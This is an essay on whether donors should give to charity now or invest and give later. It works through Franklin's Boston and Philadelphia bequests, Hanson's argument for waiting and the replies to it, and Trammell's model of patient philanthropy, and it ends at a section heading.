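# Give now or give later: investment returns and the timing of philanthropy

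## Franklin's two-hundred-year bequests, 1790 to 1990

A donor can spend money on charity now, or invest it and spend a larger sum later. Which does more good depends partly on how fast the investment grows and partly on what a dollar can achieve at each date. Benjamin Franklin, the American printer, scientist and statesman, left two small funds to grow for two centuries after his death in 1790. They are among the best documented cases of delayed giving.

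Money compounds when each year's interest stays in the fund and earns interest too. A sum X at a yearly rate i becomes X(1 + i)^t after t years. Because prices usually rise as well, growth in what a charity's money will buy depends on the real interest rate (r), the yearly return after inflation. With 5% interest and 3% inflation, r is 1.05/1.03 − 1, or about 1.9%. Small differences in r become large over long periods. In 200 years, $1,000 grows to about $52,000 at 2%, $369,000 at 3% and $17.3 million at 5%.

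### The codicil and its arithmetic

Franklin seems to have taken the idea for his bequests from a mock will published in the 1780s by the French writer Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour. In it, "Fortuné Ricard", an invented teacher of arithmetic, leaves a little money to grow at compound interest for centuries. According to Radical Translations, a database of translated political texts, the British philosopher Richard Price printed an English version and wrote in the preface that Franklin had brought him the original. *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*, a short article on the bequests, names Mathon de la Cour as Franklin's source.

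Franklin took the scheme seriously. His will of 1788 had left £2,000 to make the Schuylkill River in Pennsylvania navigable. In June 1789 he amended the will. Franklin's *Codicil to his Will* (1789) cancelled this gift, because nobody was likely to begin the work for many years, and instead gave £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he made his fortune. It recommended that Philadelphia spend part of the proceeds on the same river a century later. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts observed in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960) that he preferred a share of £100,000 in a hundred years to £2,000 at once.

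The money was not to sit idle in the meantime. Each city would lend it at 5% a year to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship, in sums of £15 to £60. A borrower needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan, and repaid a tenth of the principal each year with the interest. Unpaid managers would lend the repayments out again. Franklin's projection for each fund runs:

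- £1,000 × 1.05^100 ≈ £131,000 after the first century
- £131,000 − £100,000 spent on public works = £31,000 carried forward
- £31,000 × 131 = £4,061,000 after the second century

The city would receive £1,061,000 of the final sum and the state government £3,000,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it holds only if, for 200 years, every pound is always out on loan, every borrower repays, and nobody charges for running the scheme. Franklin conceded that he had perhaps flattered himself "with a vain fancy".

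### What the funds were worth

Both funds lasted the full term but fell far short of the projections. The projections in the table use the exchange rate of 1791, when each £1,000 became $4,444. The growth rates are calculated from the sums above them and assume that no other money entered or left the funds.

| | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Received | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| Projected after 100 years | $582,000 | $582,000 |
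| Actual | $391,000 (1891) | $172,350 (1907) |
| Paid out at the first division | $329,300 (1894) | $133,076 (1907) |
| Projected after 200 years | $18 million | $18 million |
| Actual | $4.65 million (1991) | $2.0–2.3 million (1990) |
| Yearly growth, ignoring the payout | 3.5% | 3.1–3.2% |
| Yearly growth, allowing for the payout | 4.3% | 3.9–4.0% |
| The same after inflation | 2.9% | 2.5–2.6% |

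Published figures for the funds conflict, mostly because writers give figures for different dates or different portions of the money. For Boston's first division, the court's 1960 opinion implies a principal of about $391,000 in July 1891. A lawsuit delayed the division, and by January 1894 the fund had reached $431,396. The managers set apart $322,490 for the city, which grew with interest to the $329,300 that the city treasurer received, according to the complaint in the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts' *Higginson v. Turner* (1898). By 1907, thirteen more years of interest had raised that payment to $438,742, the figure Swett gives in the city's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*.

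Sources differ on the closing figures. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) reported $4.5 million for Boston. The exact sum was $4,646,613, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). Newspapers rounded this up to nearly $5 million; a full $5 million would imply a growth rate before payouts of 3.6% rather than 3.5%. Woltman's $520,000 for Philadelphia is only the city's share. Franklin gave each city 1,061/4,061 of its fund, or 26%, so $520,000 implies a total of $2.0 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* gives $2.3 million. The lower figure fits better with the combined $6.5 million in Yenawine's dissertation, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995).

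The size of the shortfall depends on the exchange rate used. Yenawine converts Franklin's forecast at the 1791 rate and gets $36 million for the two funds together. *Ben's Life and Will*, a short history of the bequests, converts the £4,061,000 at a modern rate and gets about $7 million for each. Boston reached 26% of its target at the 1791 rate and 66% at the modern rate. The 1791 rate is the fairer test, since the money was in dollars from that year onwards.

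Growth rates that ignore payouts understate what a fund earned. Franklin projected that £1,000 would grow to £4,061,000 in 200 years, which works out to 4.2% a year if the planned payouts are ignored, although he assumed that every pound would earn 5%. Boston's fund earned about 4.3% a year when its withdrawals are taken into account. Compounded over two centuries, the shortfall of 0.7 percentage points accounts for the loss of three-quarters of the projected sum.

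Inflation reduces the returns further. American History's *Ben Franklin's Gift That Keeps On Giving* (2009) equates the original £1,000 with roughly $100,000 in 2008 dollars. Michael Meyer, who wrote a 2022 book on the bequests, puts it at about $136,000 today in the History News Network's *After His Bequest to Boost the Laboring Class*. Converted to 1990 dollars with the US consumer price index, both estimates come to about $60,000, so prices rose about fourteenfold over the funds' life, or 1.3% a year. Subtracting inflation leaves real annual returns of nearly 3% in Boston and a little over 2.5% in Philadelphia.

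Boston's fund earned a much lower real return in its second century than in its first. It grew at 4.6% a year in the first century, and almost all of that growth was real because American prices in 1890 were close to their 1790 level. In the second century it grew at 4.0% a year while prices rose by about 2.7% a year, for a real return of roughly 1.3%. A donor in 1890 who expected the first century's real return to continue would have greatly overestimated the fund's real growth over the next hundred years.

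### Why they fell short

The loans failed before the investments did. In 1837 a committee of Philadelphia's Common Council examined the fund, and *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times* reprints its findings. Of the 112 people then holding loans, 19 had repaid nothing, some after as long as 34 years. The city had let so much time pass that 58 bonds were perhaps no longer enforceable. Even if every debtor had paid, the fund would have held $23,627, not the $39,833 that compound interest should have produced. The committee thought the fund's real value was nearer $16,000.

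Boston's treasurer, William Minot, reported in an 1836 letter that guarantors had repaid, in whole or in part, at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811. Citizens therefore became reluctant to act as guarantors, and lending shrank to about one loan a year. Apprenticeship was also dying out, which removed the people Franklin had meant to help. By 1866 less than 1% of the Boston fund was out on loan, and the fund made its last loan to a tradesman in about 1886.

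This failure made Boston richer because, from 1827, the managers placed most of the idle money with the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, where it earned about 5⅓% in Minot's time, more than Franklin's tradesmen paid. (*What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?* says Boston played the stock market, but the court's history shows no diversified portfolio before 1931.) Philadelphia followed the will more closely and lost money as a result. In 1838 its treasurer, John Thomason, put the fund into the stock of the city's gas works, which slowed the fund's growth and turned it into a tool of patronage, according to PineStraw's *Follow the Money*, a review of Meyer's book.

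The gap between the cities dates almost entirely from this period. Philadelphia's fund grew at only 3.2% a year up to 1907. After that it grew at nearly 5%, faster than Boston's, but it started from only $39,000, while Boston's had already carried forward $102,000 in 1894. Early mistakes reduce the final value of such a fund the most because the losses compound every year afterward.

Several parties tried to take the money before the 200 years were up. Franklin's descendants sued in Boston and Philadelphia around 1890, arguing in Philadelphia that the bequest was void and the money theirs. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled against them on jurisdiction in *Franklin's Estate* (1892), without deciding whether a 200-year accumulation was lawful. In Boston, a dispute over who had the right to manage the fund then delayed spending for another decade. The first payout there built a trade school,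 the Franklin Union, which opened in 1908 with a matching gift from Andrew Carnegie. In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature tried to end the trust early and give the remainder to the school, but the court refused to allow this in 1960. A 1977 bill would have sent the money to Boston University, but the judges found it unconstitutional. Defeating these attempts at expropriation (the loss of a saved fund to seizure, taxation, litigation or theft) took repeated litigation.

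Value drift, a change in the aims of the people who control a fund, was a real but milder problem. Billy Penn, a local news site, reports that Philadelphia officials proposed in 1990 to spend the city's share on festivals, with Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin invited to perform. After a public outcry, the money went to scholarships in crafts and trades. In Boston, the court ruled in 1993 that the city and state should divide the fund as Franklin had directed. But the legislature then gave it to the school, according to an update appended to Nealon's 1993 report in the Boston Globe. In both cities the money eventually helped young people learn a trade, which is close to what Franklin wanted, though he had left the final choice open.

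### Imitators and the law

Other donors tried to go further, and courts and legislatures stopped most of them. The London merchant Peter Thellusson left about £600,000 when he died in 1797. He directed that most of it accumulate until every descendant alive at his death had died, when a few distant heirs would collect perhaps £19 million. According to an account by Paul Collins, quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *Let Us Give To Future*, the litigation lasted until 1859 and legal fees consumed much of the estate.

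Ten years after Franklin's death, Parliament passed the Accumulations Act 1800, which limited how long a trust could add its income to its capital. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) lists the original options as the donor's lifetime, 21 years after the donor's death, or the childhood of certain beneficiaries. Lawmakers feared great landed estates and their political power. The Commission considered that reason obsolete, but saw some merit in the objection to "dead hand" control, in which one generation ties up property that later ones might use better. Britain has since replaced the 1800 rules. In England and Wales, an Act of 2009 lifted the restriction on accumulation for new private trusts but generally limits charitable ones to 21 years or the donor's lifetime, so a new Franklin fund there could not follow the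 original plan.

American law has been more permissive, within limits. Between 1945 and 1955 the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen set up five trusts to accumulate for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay for Pennsylvania's government in place of taxes. In the first, the share of income paid out rose by one five-hundredth each year, and the rest was to compound until 2444. This alarmed people because even at 3%, $1,000 becomes nearly $7 quadrillion in a thousand years. One economist testified that the trusts would end up owning the world. No fund could do this, since returns would fall long before it held most of the world's capital, but the prospect made the trusts easy to attack.

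The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Trust of Holdeen* (1979) declared the accumulation void from the start. By then the trusts held more than $12 million by one estimate. They survived but had to pay their income each year to the Unitarian Universalist Association, which Holdeen had named as the fallback. Under the court's test, a charity may accumulate income for as long as is reasonable given the purposes and circumstances of the trust. The same court had struck down a 400-year accumulation in 1964, while the Massachusetts court upheld Franklin's 200 years in 1960. The test sets no maximum period, so a donor who wants to wait for centuries cannot know in advance how long a court will allow.

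Donors who want to provide for their families face fewer obstacles. Since a federal tax change in 1986 made long-lasting private trusts attractive to the wealthy, many American states have allowed them to last for centuries or forever (Waggoner 2011, *From Here to Eternity*). A small charitable fund can also go unnoticed. The suffragette Anna C. Mott left $1,000 in a hundred-year account that paid $215,000 to Toledo, Ohio, in 2002. The account grew by about 5.5% a year before inflation, a higher rate than either of Franklin's funds earned over two hundred years.

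### Two funds as evidence

Franklin's bequests show that a small fund can outlast a civil war, hostile heirs and two hundred years of city politics while earning a positive real return. They are weak evidence about how often this happens. People remember them because they survived, whereas a fund that a town council absorbed in 1830 would have left little trace. The two funds are also not independent trials, since they shared a founder, a set of rules and a country that became the richest in the world. Comparable sums held in Paris in the paper money of the 1790s, or in Viennese bonds in 1920, would have lost nearly all their value within a few years. Estimating the yearly risk of losing a fund requires a much wider sample that includes the failures.

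Hanson has used Franklin's example to argue for donating later, and the returns are at least consistent with that. But they measure dollars, not how much good the money did. Spending £1,000 at once in 1791 would have given sixteen young tradesmen £60 each outright, at a time when capital was scarce and a workshop could support a family for decades. Whether a trade school in 1908 and scholarships in the 1990s did more good than that depends on how much the value of an extra dollar fell as America grew richer, which records of the funds' growth cannot show.

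## Robin Hanson's argument for donating later, and the replies to it

Hanson came to the question through a dispute about discount rates, the yearly rates at which a decision-maker marks down future benefits. In about 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued against using them. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people could help the distant future enormously by investing for it, and that hardly anyone does. At 2% a year, a dollar grows by a factor of more than 10^100 in 12,000 years. A reader pointed out that no economy could ever pay that out, but the idea was harder to dismiss over shorter periods.

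### From thousand-year trusts to the end of a life

In 2010 Hanson asked why Franklin's bequests had inspired no copycats. By September 2011, when he wrote *Let Us Give To Future*, he had learned of several, most of which had failed. He concluded that many people want to give to distant generations and that the law stops them, largely because lawmakers fear that such funds would dominate the economy.

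Hanson thought the fear was misplaced. He predicted that if the law allowed long trusts, the world would save a slowly rising share of its income, so people would consume less at first and more later. Interest rates would fall as capital became plentiful, and markets would give more weight to the long term. Some people would also change their behaviour to qualify for the money. Hanson welcomed all these effects, though falling interest rates would gradually remove the reason for waiting to donate.

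The economist Tyler Cowen was less sure that the funds would grow so large. He wrote in Marginal Revolution (2011) that investment returns might not exceed economic growth in the long run, so a thousand-year trust could be huge in dollars but still small relative to the economy. He thought serious catastrophic risk would change this, because savers would earn extra for bearing it and their funds would compound faster if the world survived. Hanson replied that returns have consistently exceeded growth in the past.

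Cowen's point about risk is a reason to give that history less weight. Suppose investors want 2% a year on average but face a 1% yearly chance of losing everything. Their assets must pay about 3% in years without a disaster. Over a century with no disaster, $1 would grow to $19.80. But the chance of such a century is 37%, and the average over all outcomes is $7.20. The longest financial records come from countries that avoided ruin, so they probably overstate what a saver should expect.

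Franklin's example also fits the claim badly in its later years. Boston's fund earned about 1.3% a year after inflation in its second century, while American income per person grew by nearly 2% a year. American shares did far better than either, so whether the fund outpaced incomes depended on what its managers bought.

Hanson took the argument to Berkeley in April 2013, sharing a platform with Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The blogger Scott Alexander described the evening in Slate Star Codex's *Investment and Inefficient Charity*. Money donated today grows at the growth rate, Hanson said, while invested money grows at the real interest rate (r), and r has been higher for 3,000 years. (Here the growth rate, g, means the yearly rise in average income per person.)

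Alexander tried to refute this with numbers and failed. He supposed that $10,000 given to Ethiopia would grow at 5% a year to about $150,000 after 50 years, counting some benefit to later generations. Invested at 7%, it would reach about $300,000. He found that giving now was better only if the chance of the world ending first was above 70%. He admitted that the calculation had many problems.

Hanson then restated his case in *If More Now, Less Later* (2013). He wrote that Franklin had become a distraction, because the basic point required only that donors wait until the end of their lives. He thought waiting longer might do more good, but would bring tax problems and less control over the spending. Later that month he commented on a draft will in Econlib (2013) that left money to GiveWell's top charity. He suggested giving the money away at the age by which the donor had run a 25% risk of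 dying, which is roughly 70 for an American man. The donor would then have a 75% chance of making the gift himself.

### What savers reveal

The 2013 post also changed the condition for waiting. Hanson had required r to exceed g. He now thought this a mistake and argued that any positive r was enough, provided that future need is as great as today's. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A dollar spent today can also help the spender later, for instance by buying medicine or a new skill.
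2. Someone who saves the dollar gives up what it would buy today. They must therefore expect the savings to help their future self more than the spending would.
3. This holds for anyone who saves something or borrows less than they could.
4. If charity recipients are such people, a donor can help them more in the future by investing the money and giving them the proceeds later.
5. More help today therefore means less help later. If need stays the same and the donor cares equally about both dates, waiting is better at any positive r.

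The new condition differs less from the old one than it seems to, because growth still matters through the proviso about need. Need usually falls as incomes rise, so once a donor allows for this, r has to exceed the rate at which need falls.

Step 4 has a different problem, which is that a recipient who saves can also save the gift. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor giving $10 billion to poor people now, who invest it in a global share index at 7% and have $8.68 trillion after a century. If the donor invests the money instead and hands it over in 2126, the total is the same, but nobody can use any of it in the meantime. Poor people would probably spend much of a gift on food and medicine, but Bouchard replies that they must then value those things more than the investment.

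One reader replied that the people a donor wants to help in 2126 mostly do not exist yet. The donor could give to their ancestors, but the ancestors would spend some of the money first. If each generation spent 3% of the fund a year, about $410 billion would be left after the century, or 5% of what the fund would hold if nothing were spent. The money spent would also have helped people, many of them poorer than their descendants. Waiting is better only if the donor puts more weight on later people than the recipients do, and the economist Philip Trammell's theory starts from that difference.

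### Recipients who cannot save or borrow

Hanson allowed several exceptions. A donor should give now if growing wealth or better charities are leaving fewer worthy recipients, or if the present is a time of unusual need or danger. Donors concerned about AI later disagreed about whether they were living in such a time. The savers' argument also fails for people who save nothing and have borrowed all they can. And it covers only help that people could have bought for themselves, which excludes much of public health, such as vaccines for small children, who cannot save up for them, and disease eradication, which no single family would pay for.

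Many of the world's poorest people probably fall under the borrowing exception. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), cites estimates that an iron roof returns 7–48% a year and an unconditional cash grant 30–39%. A family that could borrow at 10% would have good reason to buy a roof that returns 20%. If it still has no roof, it probably cannot get the loan and lacks the savings to buy one outright.

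Some poor families save, in cash or livestock, and so seem to meet Hanson's condition. But how they use small sums of spare money is weak evidence of how they would use a large grant. They may be years away from affording a roof that a charity's grant would buy at once.

In reply, Hanson granted that a donor who is going to help a heavily indebted person might want to do it now. But he argued that if other people will be in the same position later, a donor can do more good by waiting and helping them instead. The argument now depends on how r compares with how quickly such people become fewer or less poor, and no longer on what savers reveal.

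### Whether good deeds earn interest

GiveWell's staff doubted that investments grow faster than the benefits of charity. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky rejected that idea on the GiveWell mailing list (2010) and explained his view in GiveWell's *Give now or give later?* (2011). He argued that people who receive help become better able to help others, so a gift earns a kind of interest. Markets pay savers for supplying resources but pay donors nothing, so he expected donors to find more unmet need and higher returns than savers do.

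Paul Christiano, who had organised the Berkeley talk, thought this argument incomplete. According to *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later* (Wiblin, 2015), he accepted that the benefits of cash grants and basic health care may compound at about 20% in the first year, but argued that this rate has to fall, or a few small gifts would eventually account for all the good in the world. As the benefits spread to more people, they eventually grow only as fast as the economy. An investor can put every gain back into the best investment available, whereas a donor cannot control what recipients and their neighbours do with theirs.

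An example shows why this favours Hanson. Suppose a gift's benefits grow at 20% for ten years and then at 2.25%, MacAskill's figure for world growth, while investments earn 5%. After twenty years:

- $1,000 given now has produced benefits worth about $7,700.
- $1,000 invested for ten years and then given, as $1,629, has produced about $10,100.

Each gift earns 20% for ten years, so that return cancels out and leaves 5% to compare with 2.25%. Waiting does more good only if the return on helping people is still above about 17% a decade later.

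### How fast need is shrinking

Hassenfeld replied at Berkeley that cheap ways of doing good are running out. In the 1960s a donor could pay for childhood vaccinations or iodised salt. Now 80% of children get their vaccines, the rest are very hard to reach, and most places that were short of iodine have iodised salt. MacAskill adds the example of smallpox, which cost $1.6 billion in today's money to eradicate, or at most $27 for each life saved. He guesses that rising wealth removes good opportunities faster than new technology and new charities create them, though not for every cause. The number of animals American farms raised for food, for example, grew from 1.8 billion in 1960 to 9.2 billion in 2015.

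For cash gifts to the poor, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* (2025) offers a way to measure this decline. Its author compares a 5.2% real return on global shares, the average of the past 125 years, with income growth of 2.62% a year at the top of the world's poorest tenth. The comparison also requires a figure for diminishing returns, the tendency of each extra dollar to do less good than the last. Economists write this as η. If η is 1, the logarithmic case, doubling a person's income halves the value to them of an extra dollar. If η is 2, it cuts the value by three-quarters. For a donation small enough not to change the recipients' incomes much, waiting t years multiplies the good it does by

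((1 + r) / (1 + g)^η)^t

Waiting is therefore better when r is greater than roughly η times g. The table shows the multiple after 30 years. The lower return allows for a 1% yearly risk of losing the fund, an adjustment the author suggests in a comment.

| | η = 1 | η = 1.59 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5.2% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.97 |
| r = 4.2% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The author began with η = 1 and later noted that GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59. Waiting still does more good with either that figure or the lower return, but combining them eliminates the gain. Donors who expect the same stock market returns can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much a poor person gains from an extra dollar.

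With η at 1 and r above g, the model also never gives a best date to donate. Ron Noble, a reader of Karnofsky's post, recognised this as the Keeler–Cretin paradox from health economics, in which nobody ever spends the money because waiting another year would always save more lives. *A Simple Case* finds that there is a best date when η is above 1. By then the fund has become so large relative to its recipients' incomes that more money would do them little good.

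Cash is only one way to help, and the best health charities may run out of room for donations within a few years. GiveWell's lists from 2015 to 2018 showed little sign of this, though three years is too short to settle the matter. In 2015 GiveWell recommended three charities that it rated 5 to 10 times as effective as cash, and by 2018 it recommended seven, rated at 5 to 15 times.

Bouchard's other argument applies to a full century. At GiveWell's estimate of $3,000 to $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves at least 1.8 million lives now. If the poorest countries are as rich in 2126 as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only 1.16 million. This assumes that the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year for a hundred years. If the cost reached only $4.7 million, waiting would save slightly more lives. But Bouchard assumes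 a high return of 7%, which favors waiting. At 5.2%, the fund would reach $1.6 trillion and save about 210,000 lives. The reader who questioned the cash example pointed out that some large region may stay poor, and that saving lives there would then stay cheap.

### Recruiting other donors early

Another reason for giving early comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In *The haste consideration*, Matt Wage (2012) compared two altruists. One does nothing for two years and then does good for the rest of their life. The other spends those two years persuading somebody at least as effective to devote their life to doing good, and then stops. The recruiter achieves at least as much in two years as the other will in a whole career. Wage concluded that resources are worth far more early than late.

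*Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later* used this against Hanson in 2013. Its author imagined a donor who gives $5,000 a year for 70 years and can recruit another committed donor for $10,000. If the donor invested the money at 5%, it would grow to $3.2 million and pay for 320 recruits. If the donor instead recruited someone every two years, and every recruit did the same, the group would reach 17 billion people. The author knew this was impossible, but thought recruitment would still grow much faster than 5% a year.

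*How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's article, estimates that the movement grew by over 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% a year in 2018–2020. Recruiters win over their closest friends first, and each further person is harder to persuade. If a movement eventually levels off, early recruiting brings it to full size sooner without making it bigger. Growth of 10% is still more than most investments earn, but that is the rate for the whole movement, and one more donation may add very little to it.

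MacAskill remained more hopeful about recruitment. He regards it as the only kind of giving whose returns a donor can capture, since new donors with similar values will spend their money much as the original donor would have. He cites Giving What We Can, an organisation he co-founded that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income. Its lowest estimate was that each $1 it received led to $6 for its recommended charities. Even if that figure is right, such an organisation can use only a limited amount of money, and the haste consideration gives no reason to buy malaria nets early. A reader of the 2013 post observed that a donor could pay for some recruiting now and save the rest.

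### Learning what to fund

Hanson agreed that donors learn from their early gifts, but thought they could start late in life, when experience would help them learn faster. Karnofsky preferred to give a fixed share of his income every year. Having his own money at stake made him think harder about where it should go, and he worried that postponing would become an excuse for never giving. One reader objected that if giving now beats saving, Karnofsky should borrow and give even more. Karnofsky replied that spreading gifts out lets a donor use each one to improve the next.

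MacAskill points out that other people do much of this learning by running trials and evaluating charities, and a donor who waits can use the results without paying for them. He calls one version of this "watch then pounce". Suppose the best charity today has a value of 1 and loses 20% of it each year, but each year also brings a 10% chance of finding one worth 2. After seven years the chance of having found it is 52%, so waiting has an expected value of 1.04, even without interest. The model leaves out the risk of losing the fund. If that risk is constant, waiting for the better charity is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing the money is lower than the yearly chance of finding the charity, which here means below about 10%.

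MacAskill also doubts that common opinion is a good guide to timing. People find it strange for a donor to save for decades, but normal for a university to spend about 5% of its endowment a year. They accept that governments borrow for social programmes, but would think it fanatical for a donor to borrow in order to give. Some of this difference may be justified, since a government can repay its loans from taxes on later growth. But he suspects that people mostly approve of whatever each institution already does.

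He thinks investment returns may matter least of the main considerations. Investing a gift for thirty years at 5% multiplies it by 4.3. When he wrote, saving a life with malaria nets cost about $3,500, while the US government spent about $7 million to save one at home. A donor who switched from programmes like the American ones after learning about the nets would save 2,000 times as many lives with the same money.

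## Philip Trammell's theory of patient philanthropy and the risks of waiting

Hanson's argument works only if investment returns outpace the decline in need, and he gave donors little reason to expect that they will. Trammell, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued that one reason is impatience. Most people would rather spend now, so they invest only if they are paid to wait, and a patient donor can collect that payment for charity. He calls this strategy patient philanthropy, which means investing charitable money, possibly for decades or centuries, to do more good later.

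### Splitting the interest rate

Economists often explain the real interest rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate, η measures diminishing returns, and δ is the public's pure time preference, the rate at which people discount a benefit only because it comes later. Savers require a return of ηg because they expect to be richer in future, when an extra dollar will matter less to them, and a further δ because they would rather have the benefit sooner.

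A donor who cares equally about people at every date loses ηg a year, because recipients grow richer too, but keeps δ. The gain from waiting is therefore δ and not the whole of r. Suppose r is 4%, g is 2% and η is 1, so that δ is 2%. With continuous compounding, after 100 years:

- The money has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55.
- Recipients are e^2, or about 7.4, times richer, so each dollar does 1/7.4 as much good.
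- The total good done has grown by 55/7.4, which is also about 7.4.

A 1% yearly chance of losing the fund cuts this to 2.7, and a 2% chance eliminates the gain. Investors earn higher returns for bearing risks that threaten everyone's wealth, such as a world war, but not for risks specific to one charity, which reduce δ by their full amount.

The split also clarifies Hanson's earlier condition that r should exceed g. When η is 1, this just means that δ is above zero.

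δ is less certain to be above zero than the formula implies. Part of the return on shares pays investors for bearing risk, and some of what looks like impatience may be doubt that a future payoff will ever arrive. Trammell has said this is the most likely way for his argument to fail, though he thinks the evidence favours some pure impatience. A donor who minds risk less than most investors could still earn the extra return for bearing it, but more of the expected gain would then come from a few lucky outcomes.

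Land prices give a rough idea of how heavily markets discount the distant future. In a podcast episode on patient philanthropy from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) discussed an example with Trammell in which a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright. Someone who buys the land and sells such a lease therefore pays about 10% of the price for the right to the land after the first century. This implies a discount rate about 2.3 percentage points above the growth rate of rents.

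Very poor people mostly do not take part in these markets, and their incomes may for a time grow faster than r. Trammell replied that their incomes cannot outgrow the rest of the world's forever. He estimated that even if poverty disappeared and the donor could give only to ordinary investors in rich countries, giving after 279 years would do more good than giving to the world's poorest people today. The investors would be about 250 times richer, but the fund, growing at 4.4% a year, would be 165,000 times larger.

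If η is 1, the remaining factor of 660 has to be weighed against the much greater value of a dollar to a poor person now. If η is 2, the factor is only 2.6, and giving now is almost certainly better. The calculation also assumes that money still does some good for people hundreds of times richer than today's investors.

### How much a lone funder should spend

None of this means that a fund should never spend. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives a formula for a fund that is the only source of money for its cause, crediting the original result to Ramsey and this version to Trammell. The funder's own discount rate, ρ, includes the yearly risk of losing the fund. η now describes how quickly the returns to the funder's own spending diminish. The reasoning has two steps:

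1. Under the best plan, moving a dollar from one year to another gains nothing. Waiting earns r, but costs ρ in risk and η times the growth of spending in diminishing returns. These balance when spending grows at (r − ρ)/η a year.
2. The fund must grow at the same rate as its spending. It earns r, so it can spend a yearly share of r − (r − ρ)/η, which is the same as (ρ + (η − 1)r)/η.

With ρ at 0.5% and r at 5%, the best share to spend each year is 0.5% if η is 1 and 2.75% if η is 2. The interest rate does not affect the result when η is 1, because the higher return on waiting exactly offsets the lower value of additional spending. If η is 0.9, the formula gives zero and the funder never starts spending. A modest disagreement about η therefore matters more than most disagreements about investment returns.

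American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 5% and spends 5% is acting as if ρ were 5%, whatever the value of η. A fund with a 5% chance of failing each year would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. Such foundations therefore either expect to fail or have other reasons to spend, an obvious one being that their founders want to see results.

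### Patient and impatient funders

Most causes have several funders, who may not be equally patient. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) modelled two funders of the same public good, something that benefits everyone who cares about it no matter who pays. Each funder has a fixed budget and decides only when to spend it.

In the simplest version, an impatient funder and a patient one both commit to a plan at the start. The impatient funder then pays for everything up to some date, and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards. The impatient funder sees no point in saving for years that the other will cover. The patient funder thinks the early years already get too much, so it saves its money for the later years, which would otherwise get too little.

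A worked case shows how long the wait can be. Let η be 1, and let the impatient funder discount at 2% a year and the patient one at 0.5%, all of it for the risk of loss. The patient funder's wait, T, then solves

e^(0.02T) = 1 + 4 × (impatient budget ÷ patient budget)

The last column of the table compares a dollar the patient funder holds until the end of the wait with one spent at the start. The comparison uses the patient funder's own values, allows for the risk of loss, and assumes that both funders commit together.

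| Patient funder's share of the money | Wait if both commit together | Wait if the impatient funder commits first | Good done by waiting, relative to spending at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 years | 53 years | 3.3 |
| 10% | 181 years | 145 years | 15 |
| 1% | 299 years | 262 years | 89 |

An impatient funder gains by committing first, because it can spend faster and run out sooner, knowing that the patient funder will then have to step in. In Trammell's example of two funds of equal size, the wait was about fifty years.

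Small patient funders gain the most from waiting. A funder with 1% of the money can hardly change what happens in the early years, but can eventually become the main source of support. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, found that the relative gain grows without limit as the patient funder's share approaches zero. But waiting longer also increases the chance of losing the fund. As the table shows, a fund with a 0.5% yearly risk of failure has only a 22% chance of surviving for 299 years.

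For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, everyone who spends money is another "funder". Trammell suggested that such a donor's fund should wait until it owns a large fraction of the world's wealth, which might take about a thousand years. He acknowledged that it would probably never get there. With a 0.5% yearly risk of failure, its chance would be 0.7%. The plan may still maximise expected welfare, but nearly all of the expected benefit depends on an outcome that almost certainly won't happen, and many donors would reasonably refuse to rely on it.

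Both funders could do better by cooperating. When they plan separately, the years around the handover get too little money. If the impatient funder saved a little more for those years and the patient one spent a little more in them, both would prefer the result. Trammell found that such cooperation becomes possible when funders can respond to each other's spending over time, though it is only one of many possible outcomes. In the 2020 paper, the patient funder can also pay the others to delay, and he often does best by investing everything until he is rich enough to subsidise them into following his preferred schedule.

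The division of labour between funders depends on a difference in patience. Two funders with the same values and discount rate should act as a single fund and apply the spending formula to their combined money. A donor who plans to wait because other funders are spending too fast needs some evidence that those funders are impatient and have not found better opportunities.

Trammell also argues that laws requiring foundations to spend a minimum amount can destroy much of the value of a patient fund. Critics of large fortunes want stricter rules. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Giving Pledge at 15* objects to wealthy families keeping money for generations in foundations and in donor-advised funds, which hold money for later gifts to charity. The Giving Pledge asks billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Fortune (2025) reported that 44 foundations tied to its signers held $120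 billion in 2023 and paid out a median of 9.2%. That is more than three times the 2.75% in the example above, although the signers' wealth was mostly growing faster than they gave it away.

### How often funds fail

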